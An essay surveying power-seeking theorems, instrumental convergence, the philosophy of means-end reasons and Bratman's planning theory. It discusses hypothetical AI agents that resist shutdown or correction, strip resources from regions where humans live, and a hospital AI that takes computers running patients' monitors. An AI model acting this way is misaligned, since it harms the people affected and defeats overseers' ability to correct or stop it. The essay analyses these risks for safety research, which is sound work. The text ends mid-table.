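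Suppose that every first action except "down" kills the player. If we can shuffle a procedure's choice only among actions, it will still usually pick one of the other four and die. If we can shuffle its choice among later outcomes instead, it will usually climb down the ladder, because most of those outcomes require the player to be alive. Convergence on survival depends on this second kind of retargetability. The random chooser in Pac-Man had it too, because it picked an ending and then reliably brought it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Their theorem does not require a goal, but applying it to survival assumes that the agent is skilled enough to bring about the outcomes it picks.

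They next look at where the player is after 1,000 steps. Suppose the agent can reach any possible screen and its reward depends on which one is showing then. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can visit other rooms, collect other items and get different scores. If there were 50,000 screens outside and 1,000 inside, at least 50 times as many reward functions would favour leaving as staying.

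An actual learning algorithm has to discover how to leave the first room. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves, whatever the reward function, so we cannot retarget it away from the room. Suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, and we reward the agent for the items it holds at the end. If the trained agent stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards then yields an agent that leaves to get the sword. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores the game much more thoroughly, is probably more retargetable still. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, since an algorithm is impressive partly because people can direct it towards many different results.

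In these examples, the training process is retargetable. It takes in a reward function and produces an agent, which can itself be inflexible. The theorem applies whether the agent looks ahead to the sword, reacts to each screen from habit, or has a stored value for leaving rooms. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a trained agent's goal need not be its reward function. Rewards change the network during training, but they do not guarantee that it will pursue reward in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that very capable agents will have internal goals that vary with the reward function, but the theorem does not establish this.

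### Taking resources from a region

A theorem about resources requires no counting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. These actions change the regions and can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and the agent simply carries out the best feasible strategy:

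agent's strategy = the feasible strategy with the highest utility U

U includes no term for resources, so the agent doesn't value any left over at the end. Benson-Tilsen and Soares look for purely instrumental actions in a region to which the agent is indifferent. They call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it never reduces the agent's resources in the long run and at some point increases them. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually return more energy than it takes to build them.

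If an optimal strategy leaves enough spare resources for a cheap lunch in that region, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy does. Even an agent that cares about the region will take its resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

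Benson-Tilsen and Soares's worked example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which leaves the bit permanently useless, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it cares about some regions more than others. If it doesn't care about a region at all, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it will burn all of that region's bits except perhaps one. In a region it does care about, at most one 0 will remain, because it will set the others to 1 or burn them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask us to imagine that humans live in one of these regions. The agent will change that region whether or not it cares about it, and the inhabitants probably want something more complicated than having every bit set to 1.

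This agent is almost a pure enumerator. It compares whole strategies by their results and has no standing desire for energy. But it has to find the best of all feasible strategies, which would require something close to omniscience in the real world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their model may be of little use for predicting which strategies a limited agent will find. For example, the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to build solar panels if it never thinks of them.

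### Agents with random desires

Gallow also assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, but one whose desires are drawn at random. How strongly it wants one outcome is independent of how strongly it wants another, and on average it wants them all equally. Gallow counts the agent's own choices as part of the outcome, so an agent that calculates pi might dislike stopping to gather materials. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one brings it great wealth. With n actions, it has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one, which is 25% for three actions.

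Gallow nevertheless finds three biases:

- Towards leaving less to chance. A gamble averages over outcomes the agent likes and outcomes it dislikes, so its expected utility tends to be middling. An action with a certain outcome is more often the best of three or more options, and also more often the worst. This result assumes that the strengths of desire follow a normal distribution.
- Towards keeping its desires. Suppose the agent can keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and certainly end up with *a*. It will change them only if it prefers that route to both of the others, which happens one time in three if we draw all three values in the same way.
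- Towards having more choices later. Suppose there is a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when the agent takes one. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.

The third bias holds both for an agent that picks a plan on the first day and sticks to it and for one that decides anew each day after predicting its own later choices. An agent can therefore favour keeping its options open without storing a plan.

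Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. For survival, Gallow imagines a game where the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias towards having more choices makes the agent more likely to pull the trigger. This shows that keeping options open is not the same as staying alive, though Gallow accepts that the two can coincide in particular decisions. But the example depends on the safe option ending all further choices, whereas a surviving agent can normally go on choosing.

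*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* assumes less about the distribution of desires. Its agent moves through a decision tree in which its choices and chance events determine one of a finite number of outcomes. Each branch offers a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. The paper treats the agent's utility function as random and assumes that swapping outcomes does not change the probabilities, that no range of utility functions is ruled out, and that the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

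At each fork, the agent takes the branch whose best lottery has the highest expected utility, regardless of its past choices. The paper models the agent's instrumental goals as dispositions to choose between branches. If an agent consistently prefers branches where it has more money, money is an instrumental goal for it in this sense. An enumerator that erases its calculations after every step can have such a goal without storing anything.

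Suppose we rank branches by how much power they give. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked of two branches as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked branch, and *absolutely* convergent if it takes that branch with probability 1. Each must hold for every permitted distribution of desires. The strength of the convergence depends on how we define power:

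- If one branch offers every lottery that the other does and some more, convergence is strict but not absolute, since the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries. Survival usually has this advantage over death, if we assume that a living agent could do nothing and get the same result as a dead one.
- If the agent can also improve on every lottery in the weaker branch by shifting some probability towards whatever it prefers, convergence is absolute. An all-purpose resource might approximate this.
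- If one branch offers more lotteries only after we swap some of the outcomes, convergence may be merely weak. Suppose one branch gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second branch has more options, but an agent will take it only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which is an even bet.

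Some branches cannot be ranked by power without knowing more about the agent's desires. For example, an agent might choose between two branches that each lead to one of the same four outcomes. On the first branch, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the others equally likely. On the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that thinks three of the outcomes perfect and one worthless does better on the first branch, where ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, against 5/6 on the second. An agent that thinks only one outcome perfect and the rest worthless does better on the second branch, where raising the chance of the good outcome gives it 1/2, against 1/3 on the first.

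Absolute power avoids this problem. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can always get its favourite, so no other position is better for it, whatever it desires. This is why the paper's conclusion focuses on agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent among many others of similar strength will rarely have such a chance, and might lose a great deal by trying.

### From most goals to one agent

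Even if most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, the next system someone trains might not have one of those goals. Turner (2022) reasons in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this kind of inference in two papers.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it will shut itself down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of some other state would give us an agent that avoids shutdown, but it wouldn't change what the original agent does. Counting such agents could still be relevant if training might easily have produced one of them instead. But Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out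 that the theorems leave out developers, who choose rewards for a purpose rather than shuffling them. In the universe of bits, for instance, developers could make the agent care most about the region where humans live.

That would stop the agent from stripping the region to improve other regions, but the agent would still turn the region's bits into 1s, whether or not the inhabitants wanted that. Influence over a goal therefore helps only if the designers can describe what they want and get the system to adopt it.

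Thorstad also objects to the method of counting states. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can wander harmlessly but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could accept this, but then developers would have an easy way to keep agents harmless. Or we could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has sympathy for this reply but notes that it abandons the method of counting states. The objection seems right, because the size of the majority of reward functions depends on how finely we divide the world into states, and real goals often treat large groups of states as equivalent.

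Turner and colleagues conceded from the start that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. They argued that it may still be hard to find reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli's n gives a rough measure of this difficulty. If n is 1,000, at least 1,000 parameters lead an agent to resist shutdown for every one that leads it to accept. Training must then favour the accepting parameters by at least 1,000 to one, on average, before acceptance becomes as likely as resistance.

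Training can easily overcome odds like these in simple cases. Turner and Tadepalli observe that if we reward an agent only for being in its initial state, any reasonable algorithm will teach it to stay there, although very few reward functions favour doing so. We therefore cannot predict what a trained system will do from the ratio alone. We also need to know how reliably training produces the goals that designers intend, and that requires experiments.

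*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends random desires as a way to represent ignorance of an agent's goals, without claiming that real systems will have them. It also says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. This is a good defense for someone who knows nothing about the system's goals. The system's developers chose the training data and tested the result, so they should know more, and their estimate could be much lower or higher.

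Thorstad also argues that the theorems do not show how much power an agent would seek. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

The objection to counting goals does not affect all of the theorems. When convergence is absolute, every agent with any preference takes the more powerful branch, so it doesn't matter which goals are common. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove what an agent will do if it doesn't care about a region and could use its resources elsewhere. Someone who doubts that these results apply to a real system has to question whether the system meets their demanding conditions. Russell's argument about the coffee robot likewise depends on what that robot wants and expects, not on how many other goals a robot could have had.

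## How reasons pass from ends to means

Russell's coffee robot presses the button because it wants to deliver the coffee and expects the button to help. Bostrom describes such agents as having instrumental reasons. On his account, an agent with a reason to reach some goal also has a reason to stay in existence or gather resources. Philosophers say that reasons *transmit* from ends to means, but disagree about when this happens. If a fact about the world can give an agent a reason for a means it has never thought of, having an instrumental reason doesn't require a subgoal, though acting on that reason still might.

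In this literature, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, though stronger reasons against the action can outweigh it. Philosophers disagree about which ends supply reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) contrasts desire-based theories, on which an agent has reason to do whatever best satisfies its strongest desires, with value-based theories, on which only worthwhile ends supply reasons. On a desire-based theory, a paperclip maximizer has reason to make paperclips, and so perhaps to collect metal. On a value-based theory, it probably has neither reason, though it may well collect metal anyway. Principles of transmission are compatible with both kinds of theory because they only concern what follows once an agent has a reason to pursue an end.

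### Necessary means and any means

Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, compare a cautious principle with a generous one:

- *Necessary Means Transmission*. If an agent has a reason to do E, and it cannot do E without doing M, then it has a reason to do M.
- *Liberal Transmission*. If an agent has a final reason to do E, and M is a means of any kind to E, then it has a reason to do M.

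A final reason for an action is one that does not come from the action's being a means to something else. A means to an end is anything the agent can do intentionally that will help bring that end about.

Few philosophers object to the cautious principle, but it doesn't cover enough cases. Someone who has to be in Oxford by noon could take a train, a bus or a taxi. None is necessary, so the principle gives no reason to take any of them. Liberal Transmission gives a reason to take each, but it also gives many other reasons.

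Suppose you promised a friend a birthday surprise. You could keep the promise by cutting off your hand and giving it to them, so Liberal Transmission implies that you have a reason to cut off your hand. Or suppose you are the president of a powerful country and have a mild headache. A pill would cure it, but so would launching a nuclear missile that immediately killed you and hundreds of thousands of others. Liberal Transmission implies that you have a reason to launch the missile. Kiesewetter and Gertken call this the Too Many Reasons problem.

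A defender of Liberal Transmission could redescribe the final reason as a reason to avoid pain in ways that don't harm people, rather than simply a reason to avoid pain. But the principle also generates reasons for hopelessly ineffective and wasteful means, so every final reason would need a long clause to exclude them all, which Kiesewetter and Gertken consider artificial.

A more popular reply, from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, is that you do have a reason to launch the missile, but other reasons massively outweigh it. Saying that there is a reason to do something usually suggests that the reason is strong enough to affect the decision, so mentioning such a weak one sounds wrong even though it exists.

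Kiesewetter and Gertken give two answers. First, we have far more reason to save a thousand valuable paintings than to save one other painting, but it doesn't sound odd to say that we have a reason to save the one. Second, speakers can cancel the misleading suggestion by agreeing beforehand that "a reason" may be too weak to matter, and Kiesewetter and Gertken find that it still seems wrong to say that a headache is a reason to launch a missile. The second answer is better, but it depends on an intuition that some of their opponents don't share. Kiesewetter and Gertken describe the problem as a considerable disadvantage of Liberal Transmission, not as a refutation.

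They propose replacing the liberal principle with narrower ones. Under one, an agent has a reason to do whatever is a necessary part of an optimal way of achieving its end. Optimal ways are effective, use few resources and leave the agent free to do other things it has reason to do. Under another, an agent with a final reason to do E has a reason to take *some* means to E. This does not imply a reason for each particular means, so your reason to do something about the headache gives you no reason to launch the missile.

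One might object that these principles leave out reasons we clearly have. Suppose you can rescue someone from an island either quickly by boat or by swimming for several exhausting hours. Swimming is not optimal, but you surely have more reason to swim than to do nothing. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that "more reason" can mean that one option is better overall. We have more reason to touch our noses than to kill an innocent person, even if nothing counts in favour of touching our noses. Similarly, swimming is better than doing nothing because you have a strong reason not to do nothing.

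The choice of principle makes a large difference to the convergence thesis. Money, energy and computers help at least a little with most things, so under Liberal Transmission almost every agent has some reason to acquire them. Even the robot fetching a quart of milk has a reason to buy the dairy. Convergence is then nearly trivial and of little use for predicting behavior, since the reasons may be as weak as the president's reason to launch the missile. Under the narrower principles, an agent has a reason to acquire a particular resource only if doing so is part of an optimal way of reaching its goal. Showing that most agents have such a reason would take much the same work as showing that acquiring the resource passes Arbital's test for a convergent strategy.

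### How much weight a means receives

The philosopher Niko Kolodny has proposed that a reason for an end gives a reason for a means whenever there is some chance that the means will help bring about the end. The strength of the reason for the means depends on that chance and on the strength of the reason for the end.

In *Ends to Means*, Bedke (2017) argues that this can rank options wrongly. A hostile state has launched a nuclear missile, and the defenders have already fired one interceptor, which has a 50% chance of stopping it. They can either fire a second interceptor or send an electromagnetic pulse. The second interceptor can help only if the first one misses, and then it has a 50% chance of hitting, so its chance of helping is 25%. The pulse would act before the first interceptor arrives and has a 40% chance of disabling the missile. But the total chance of stopping the missile is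 75% with the second interceptor and only 70% with the pulse. The defenders should fire the second interceptor, although the pulse is more likely to help.

One could instead multiply the strength of the reason for the end by the total chance of achieving it, which is how Bedke thinks Kolodny's view may work in practice. Bedke prefers to count only the improvement over the worst available option:

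weight of M = weight of E × (P(E | M) − P(E | worst option))

Consider Bedke's example of someone who wants to finish a paper and can stay at home, go to the park or go to the cinema. If we give finishing the paper a weight of 100, the two methods yield these weights:

| Option | Chance of finishing | Weight measured from zero | Weight measured from the worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.75 | 75 | 50 |
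| Go to the park | 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| Go to the cinema | 0.25 | 25 | 0 |

Measuring from zero gives going to the cinema a weight of 25, although no other option would make finishing the paper less likely. Bedke thinks it is odd to call going to the cinema a means to finishing the paper. But his own method makes an option's weight depend on which other options are available, and he admits he is torn between the two methods.

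The choice does not affect which option is best. Subtracting the same number from every weight leaves their order unchanged, and in both columns staying at home beats the park by 25. The same holds with several ends, if we can weigh them all on one scale. An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility will therefore choose the option with the greatest weight, even if it never assigns a weight to any means.

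For the coffee robot, pressing the button raises the chance of delivery from 0.99 to 1. If delivery has a weight of 100, pressing has an advantage of 1. Any competing reason with a weight above 1 would stop the robot from pressing the button, but this robot has no other reasons. If the human were certain to switch the robot off, the advantage would be 100.

Stegenga (2012), in *Probabilizing the end*, also holds that a means must raise the probability of its end. Someone who drinks a lot of whiskey and gets into a bar fight will probably still be alive at midnight, but the fight is not a means to surviving. Kolodny can answer that the fight doesn't help to bring survival about, but Stegenga finds the notion of helping too obscure and uses a ratio of probabilities instead:

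LR = P(M | E) / P(M | not E)

Reasons pass from the end to the means if this ratio is above 1. Suppose 80% of people who lose weight have been exercising, compared with 60% of people who don't lose weight. The ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so wanting to lose weight gives a moderate reason to exercise. If half of all people lose weight, exercising raises the chance of losing weight from 50% to about 57%.

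The ratio can't rule out absurd means, although Stegenga hopes it will. Stegenga calculates a ratio of 0.001/0.3, or about 0.003, for buying a lottery ticket as a means to getting rich, and concludes that the end gives no reason to buy one. But the 0.001 is the proportion of rich people who *won* a lottery, whereas the formula requires the proportion who *bought a ticket*. If the other rich people bought tickets as often as everyone else, the ratio is about 1.002, which gives a very weak reason to buy one. In general, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the means makes the end more likely. The president's missile makes relief from the headache more likely, so it passes the test too.

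The ratio does explain why superfluous means receive little or no weight. In Stegenga's example, a student does brilliantly in every exam without studying, so wanting to do well gives her almost no reason to study. Likewise, if the coffee robot is already certain to deliver the coffee, that goal gives it no reason to acquire a second battery.

### Means the agent will not follow up

Sometimes a necessary means is useless because the agent won't take the other steps needed to reach the end. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, you ought to see your doctor, and to do that you must take a day off work. But if you took the day off, you wouldn't go to the doctor and would instead sit at home feeling anxious and get no work done.

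*Actualists* think that what you ought to do depends on what you would in fact do, so you ought to go to work. *Possibilists* think it depends only on what you could do, so you ought to take the day off and see the doctor. Kiesewetter (2018) defends possibilism in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*.

Most actualists agree that you still ought to see the doctor, since unwillingness is no excuse. So they hold that you ought to do two things you can't do together. Kiesewetter argues that this cannot be the "ought" we use in deciding what to do. If you believed both claims, you would have to intend two actions you know to be incompatible, or fail to intend something you believe you ought to do. Either would be irrational, and true beliefs about what you ought to do shouldn't force you to be irrational.

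If you aren't going to see the doctor, you still seem to get something right by going to work. Kiesewetter explains this by saying that you ought to make sure that *if* you won't see the doctor, you don't take the day off. You can comply either by going to work or by seeing the doctor, so it doesn't follow that you ought to go to work.

The philosopher Stephen White objected that the conflicting beliefs don't cause the irrationality. In his view, you are already irrational because you won't see the doctor, and the beliefs are a response to that. Kiesewetter answers that the beliefs can be a response to one mistake and also cause another.

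White also attacked the principle on which Kiesewetter had based transmission, that a reason for one option is an equally strong reason against any option incompatible with it. Suppose four actions would achieve the same end equally well, and you can combine the first three but not with the fourth. The principle then implies that there are three reasons against the fourth action, although it is as good as the others. Kiesewetter replies that reasons derived from the same end don't add up in this way. He also restricts the principle to reasons that one cannot ignore without some loss. If two counters sell tickets to the same concert, the chance to buy at one is not a reason against buying at the other.

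This dispute is about what agents ought to do, which doesn't settle what they will do. A planner that chooses each action by its expected results won't buy steel for a factory it predicts it will never build, and actualists would advise the same. So even if possibilists are right about what agents ought to do, their view is a poor guide to which resources such a planner will gather. Bedke notes that his own measure resembles actualism in treating the agent's future actions as given.

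White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, suggests treating useless steps differently. White could spend an afternoon with a friend who lives north of the river, or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south. Visiting the friend would be worthwhile and requires crossing the river, but if White has decided on the exhibition, crossing the river would be a waste of time. Kolodny can explain this by probability, since someone going to the exhibition is unlikely to reach the friend's house. White objects that, on this account, merely choosing an end would strengthen a person's reasons to take the steps towards it, even if it was the worse choice.

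In White's solution, the reason favours crossing the river *in order to* visit the friend, rather than crossing it for any purpose. White extends this to means that aren't necessary, such as booking a table as one step towards thanking someone with a dinner. The reason favours taking the step as part of that plan, provided the plan has no superfluous steps. On this view, an agent that piles up money with no further purpose does not act on the instrumental reason to acquire money, even if it behaves for a while like an agent that does.

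### When a means to a means defeats the end

Suppose you have a final reason to make a friend happy. Buying him a present is a means to that, so you have a reason to buy one. One way to get the money is to steal it from him, and one way to steal it is to kill him. If each reason could generate the next, your reason to make your friend happy would give you a reason to kill him.

Bedke calls this the problem of subversion. Every step looks plausible on its own, but the last one makes the original end impossible. Kiesewetter and Gertken avoid the problem by allowing only final reasons to generate reasons, both under Liberal Transmission and under their own narrower principles. On their view, whether you have a reason to kill your friend depends on whether killing him would help to make him happy, not on whether it would help you to steal from him. Bedke's formula likewise compares each action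 directly with the end. He says in a footnote that Kolodny's principle needs an extra clause to stop people from applying it repeatedly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kenny, who has a reason to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. To do that he must bake a loaf, and one way to do so would be to bake a giant loaf. But a giant loaf would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake.

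A purely logical version shows that chaining reasons carelessly can give an agent a reason to do anything. To deliver the coffee, the robot must make it true that it delivers the coffee or floods the kitchen. Flooding the kitchen is sufficient to make that true. If reasons pass first to necessary means and then to sufficient means, the robot therefore has a reason to flood the kitchen, and the same argument works for any other act.

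A chain of necessary means is safe, because if an agent cannot reach the end without A, and cannot get A without B, then it cannot reach the end without B. The robot in the kitchen goes wrong by switching from what is necessary to what is sufficient. The friend's case goes wrong because presents make people happy only under normal conditions, which include being alive. A planner that works back through means that are only sufficient, or that work only under normal conditions, has to check each new step against the end itself. Yudkowsky's cleanly causal goal system does this by tracing the whole route.

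These philosophers are discussing which reasons exist, so applying their work to the subgoals an agent stores in memory is an interpretation. But an agent that stores "get a present" and then plans from that item alone makes the inference they want to block. Suppose an AI system that serves a hospital concludes that more computers would help it care for the patients, and stores "get more computers". If it later looks only for the cheapest way to get computers, it might take the ones that run the patients' monitors. It could use the same subgoal safely if it checked how each new plan would affect the patients. The danger therefore comes from planning as if the subgoal were a final goal, which an agent can do without coming to value computers for their own sake.

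### What coherence requires

Transmission is about the reasons an agent has, while *means-end coherence* is about whether its intentions and beliefs fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent is incoherent if it intends to do E and believes that it will do E only if it now intends to do M, but does not intend to do M.

What an agent can coherently intend does not always match what it has reason to do. Someone who wants a gin and tonic may mistake a bottle of petrol for gin. This person can coherently intend to mix the petrol with tonic, but has no reason to do so if reasons depend on the facts. Now suppose that the only gin in the house is in a cellar the person has never heard of. The facts give the person a reason to go to the cellar, but staying upstairs is not incoherent. Some philosophers hold that reasons depend on the agent's evidence instead. Even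 then, an agent may have a reason to take a means it has not considered, if it has never drawn the conclusion that its evidence supports.

An agent needs few intentions to be coherent. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that this is bound to cause pain, but she needn't intend the pain, because she can pull the tooth without intending it. A new doctoral student knows that graduating will require some final paperwork but needn't yet intend to submit it. The coffee robot may believe that it can deliver the coffee only if it stays on. If it also expects to stay on without doing anything, it can coherently lack the intention to protect its switch. It needs that intention only once it believes that it won't deliver the coffee without it. Extra money or computing power is rarely necessary for a goal, so an agent can usually be coherent without intending to acquire either.

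There are two ways to state the requirement. On the *narrow-scope* reading, if you intend an end and believe that you must intend a certain means to achieve it, you are required to intend the means. If this describes what people ought to do, it leads to what philosophers call bootstrapping. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) gives the example of someone who adopts the bizarre aim of filling their stomach with any liquid at all and thereby acquires a reason to drink a glass of petrol.

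On the *wide-scope* reading, you are required to intend the means, give up the end or give up the belief that connects them, but the requirement doesn't settle which. Rippon compares this with a point in logic. It is necessarily true that if the cat is on the mat, then something is on the mat. But even if the cat is on the mat, it doesn't follow that something is *necessarily* on the mat. Likewise, even if you are required to take the means if you intend the end, and you do intend the end, it doesn't follow that you are required to take the means.

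The wide-scope reading also explains why a person can pursue a bad end rationally. Rippon calls people who take the means to such ends "clever" and those who don't "obtuse". Only the clever person meets the requirement, whether or not either has any reason to pursue the end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes two difficulties with this reading. First, the reading treats all three ways of becoming coherent alike, although dropping a belief just because it is inconvenient seems less rational than the other two. Second, suppose a ruler intends to stay in power, believes that this requires intending to kill a rival, and cannot change either attitude. The ruler can then become coherent only by intending the killing. If the ruler ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever coherence requires, then the ruler ought to intend to kill the rival after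 all. Defenders of the reading can deny that people who ought to be coherent ought to do whatever coherence requires, or deny that there is any reason to be coherent when one cannot revise one's ends.

A machine with a fixed final goal is in a similar situation to the ruler. If its beliefs about the means are also well supported, it can become coherent only by intending the means. Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity implies that even a machine that could change its goal would usually have an instrumental reason not to. We can therefore reasonably predict that a coherent machine of this kind will intend the means it believes are necessary. This prediction doesn't depend on the outcome of the dispute over scope, which is about whether the machine *ought* to intend them.

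### From having a reason to acting on it

An agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Rippon notes that omitting a means one doesn't know about is not irrational.

To act on an instrumental reason, an agent needs some awareness of how the action serves the end. One argument for Liberal Transmission is that someone who knowingly takes a means to a worthwhile end acts for a reason, so there must be a reason for that particular means. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that the agent need only see the action as a *way* of doing something it has reason to do. Buridan's ass starves between two equally attractive piles of hay because it has no decisive reason to choose either one. It could save itself by noticing that eating from one pile is a way of eating hay.

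If they are right, an agent can act on an end without first concluding that the means is worth pursuing in its own right. It needs an end, a belief that the action would serve the end, and a decision procedure that uses the belief. Kiesewetter adds that the agent must intend to do what it ultimately has reason to do. For example, a doctor who has decided not to treat the more urgent of two patients cannot turn the other away *in order to* treat the urgent one.

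The enumerator in the building has all of these without forming even a considered subgoal, because its belief that "workshop, then door B" ends in the right room is enough to guide its first step. The table follower takes the same step but has no belief about where it leads, so it does what the enumerator has reason to do, but not for that reason.

Recognising a means also takes more than having the right information. A person may know that the milk will run out tomorrow and that the shops will be shut, but not think to buy milk today. A stored subgoal could make up for such a lapse. Someone who always buys milk on Saturdays doesn't need to work out each week that the shops will be shut on Sunday.

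White's view may also require an agent to intend the rest of its plan when it takes a step, if an instrumental reason favours the step only as part of that plan. The enumerator chooses the workshop because of a sequence that continues through door B, but it erases that sequence as soon as it is inside. Whether it ever intended to go through door B depends on what an intention is. If an intention is just the plan that explains the present step, the enumerator had one. But the philosopher Michael Bratman, on whose work White draws, treats intentions as commitments that frame an agent's later deliberation, and the enumerator keeps nothing that could do this.

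## When an agent should keep a plan and when it should think again

The enumerator works out a route to room B, takes the first step and erases the rest. People seldom act like this. A traveller who decides on Monday to fly home on Sunday doesn't reconsider the decision every day. Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention around this fact. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treats an intention as part of a larger, partial plan that guides the agent's further thinking as well as its actions. Such an agent stores some of its subgoals. Whether storing them helps depends on how long the agent takes to think and how quickly the world changes.

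### Settling things in advance

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why agents form intentions for the future when they could decide everything at the moment of action. His first reason is that deliberation takes time, and agents often have too little of it when they must act. His second is that people need to coordinate their activities, both with one another and with their own later activities. For example, a spouse can plan to meet a Sunday flight only if the traveller has already decided to take it.

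Such plans start out incomplete. Bratman intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't yet decided how to reach the airport. Means-end coherence requires him to decide this in time, so the plan gives him a problem to solve. His plan to see an old friend that afternoon rules out one solution, the afternoon limousine. He only has to compare taking a cab or a bus after the meeting, weighing speed and convenience against cost.

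"Get to the airport" is a stored subgoal here, because Bratman reasons from it without asking again whether to go home. The AI system in the hospital also reasoned from a stored subgoal, and it took the computers that ran the patients' monitors. Bratman's requirement that an agent's plans be consistent gives some protection against this mistake. If the system had also planned to keep the monitors running, the requirement would have ruled out taking those computers. However, it doesn't protect things the agent cares about but hasn't yet planned for.

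Stored intentions would save an agent little time if it reconsidered them at every opportunity. Suppose you have chosen to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. When you arrive, the tickets cost more than you expected, or you learn that a string quartet is playing nearby. If you reconsidered, you might still choose the theatre, or you might change your mind and gain enough to justify the trouble. You might also change your mind but gain too little to justify it, since you would have to rearrange whatever you had planned around the theatre. Bratman concludes that in this last case it is reasonable to watch the play, even though you would have chosen the quartet if you had started from scratch.

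A recomputing planner always starts from scratch. It treats its plans the way the philosopher Donald Davidson treated intentions, which he described as "like an interim report" on what currently seems best. This would be the right way to treat plans if thinking took no time or resources.

You usually can't tell whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile without doing much of the reconsidering. Bratman therefore thinks people mostly rely on habits of reconsidering after some kinds of news and ignoring others. He judges these habits by their long-run results, including their effect on other people. For example, friends are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely cancels. If a habit is good enough by this standard, it is reasonable to follow it even on some occasions when reconsidering would have led to a better result.

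Bratman makes an exception for cases where the agent can plainly see that it would do better to reconsider. He wants to avoid an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against following moral rules for the sake of their good results. If you keep a rule only because keeping it does good, and you can see that breaking it this time would do more good, keeping it anyway looks like superstition.

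### An architecture for agents with limited time

Bratman then worked with two AI researchers, David Israel and Martha Pollack, to turn the theory into a design. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), they object to the usual picture of an agent that computes the best available action at each instant. A real agent needs time to compute, and meanwhile the world may change in ways that undermine the agent's initial assumptions.

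Their design is a *belief-desire-intention architecture*, which means that it represents all three fairly directly. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the three as the system's informational, motivational and deliberative states. The system keeps its adopted plans separate from its library of recipes, which are beliefs about which actions produce which effects. The agent then reasons as follows:

1. A means-end reasoner takes each incomplete plan and proposes ways to fill it in. If the agent has decided to read a certain book, it might propose going to the library or to the bookshop.
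2. An opportunity analyser proposes further options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
3. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans. The filter has to be much quicker than full deliberation, so it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. A quick filter may let some conflicts through or block some harmless options.
4. A filter override runs alongside the filter. It holds a list of conditions serious enough to reopen a plan. If a conflicting option meets one of them, the agent considers the option after all.
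5. The agent weighs the options that remain against one another, and against any plan that the override has reopened. It adds the result to its plans.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plan, and *bold* when it carries on regardless. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a faulty display, expecting to replace the picture tube, and brings a new tube along. They describe six things that might happen next:

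| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was this worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, because it saves an expensive tube |
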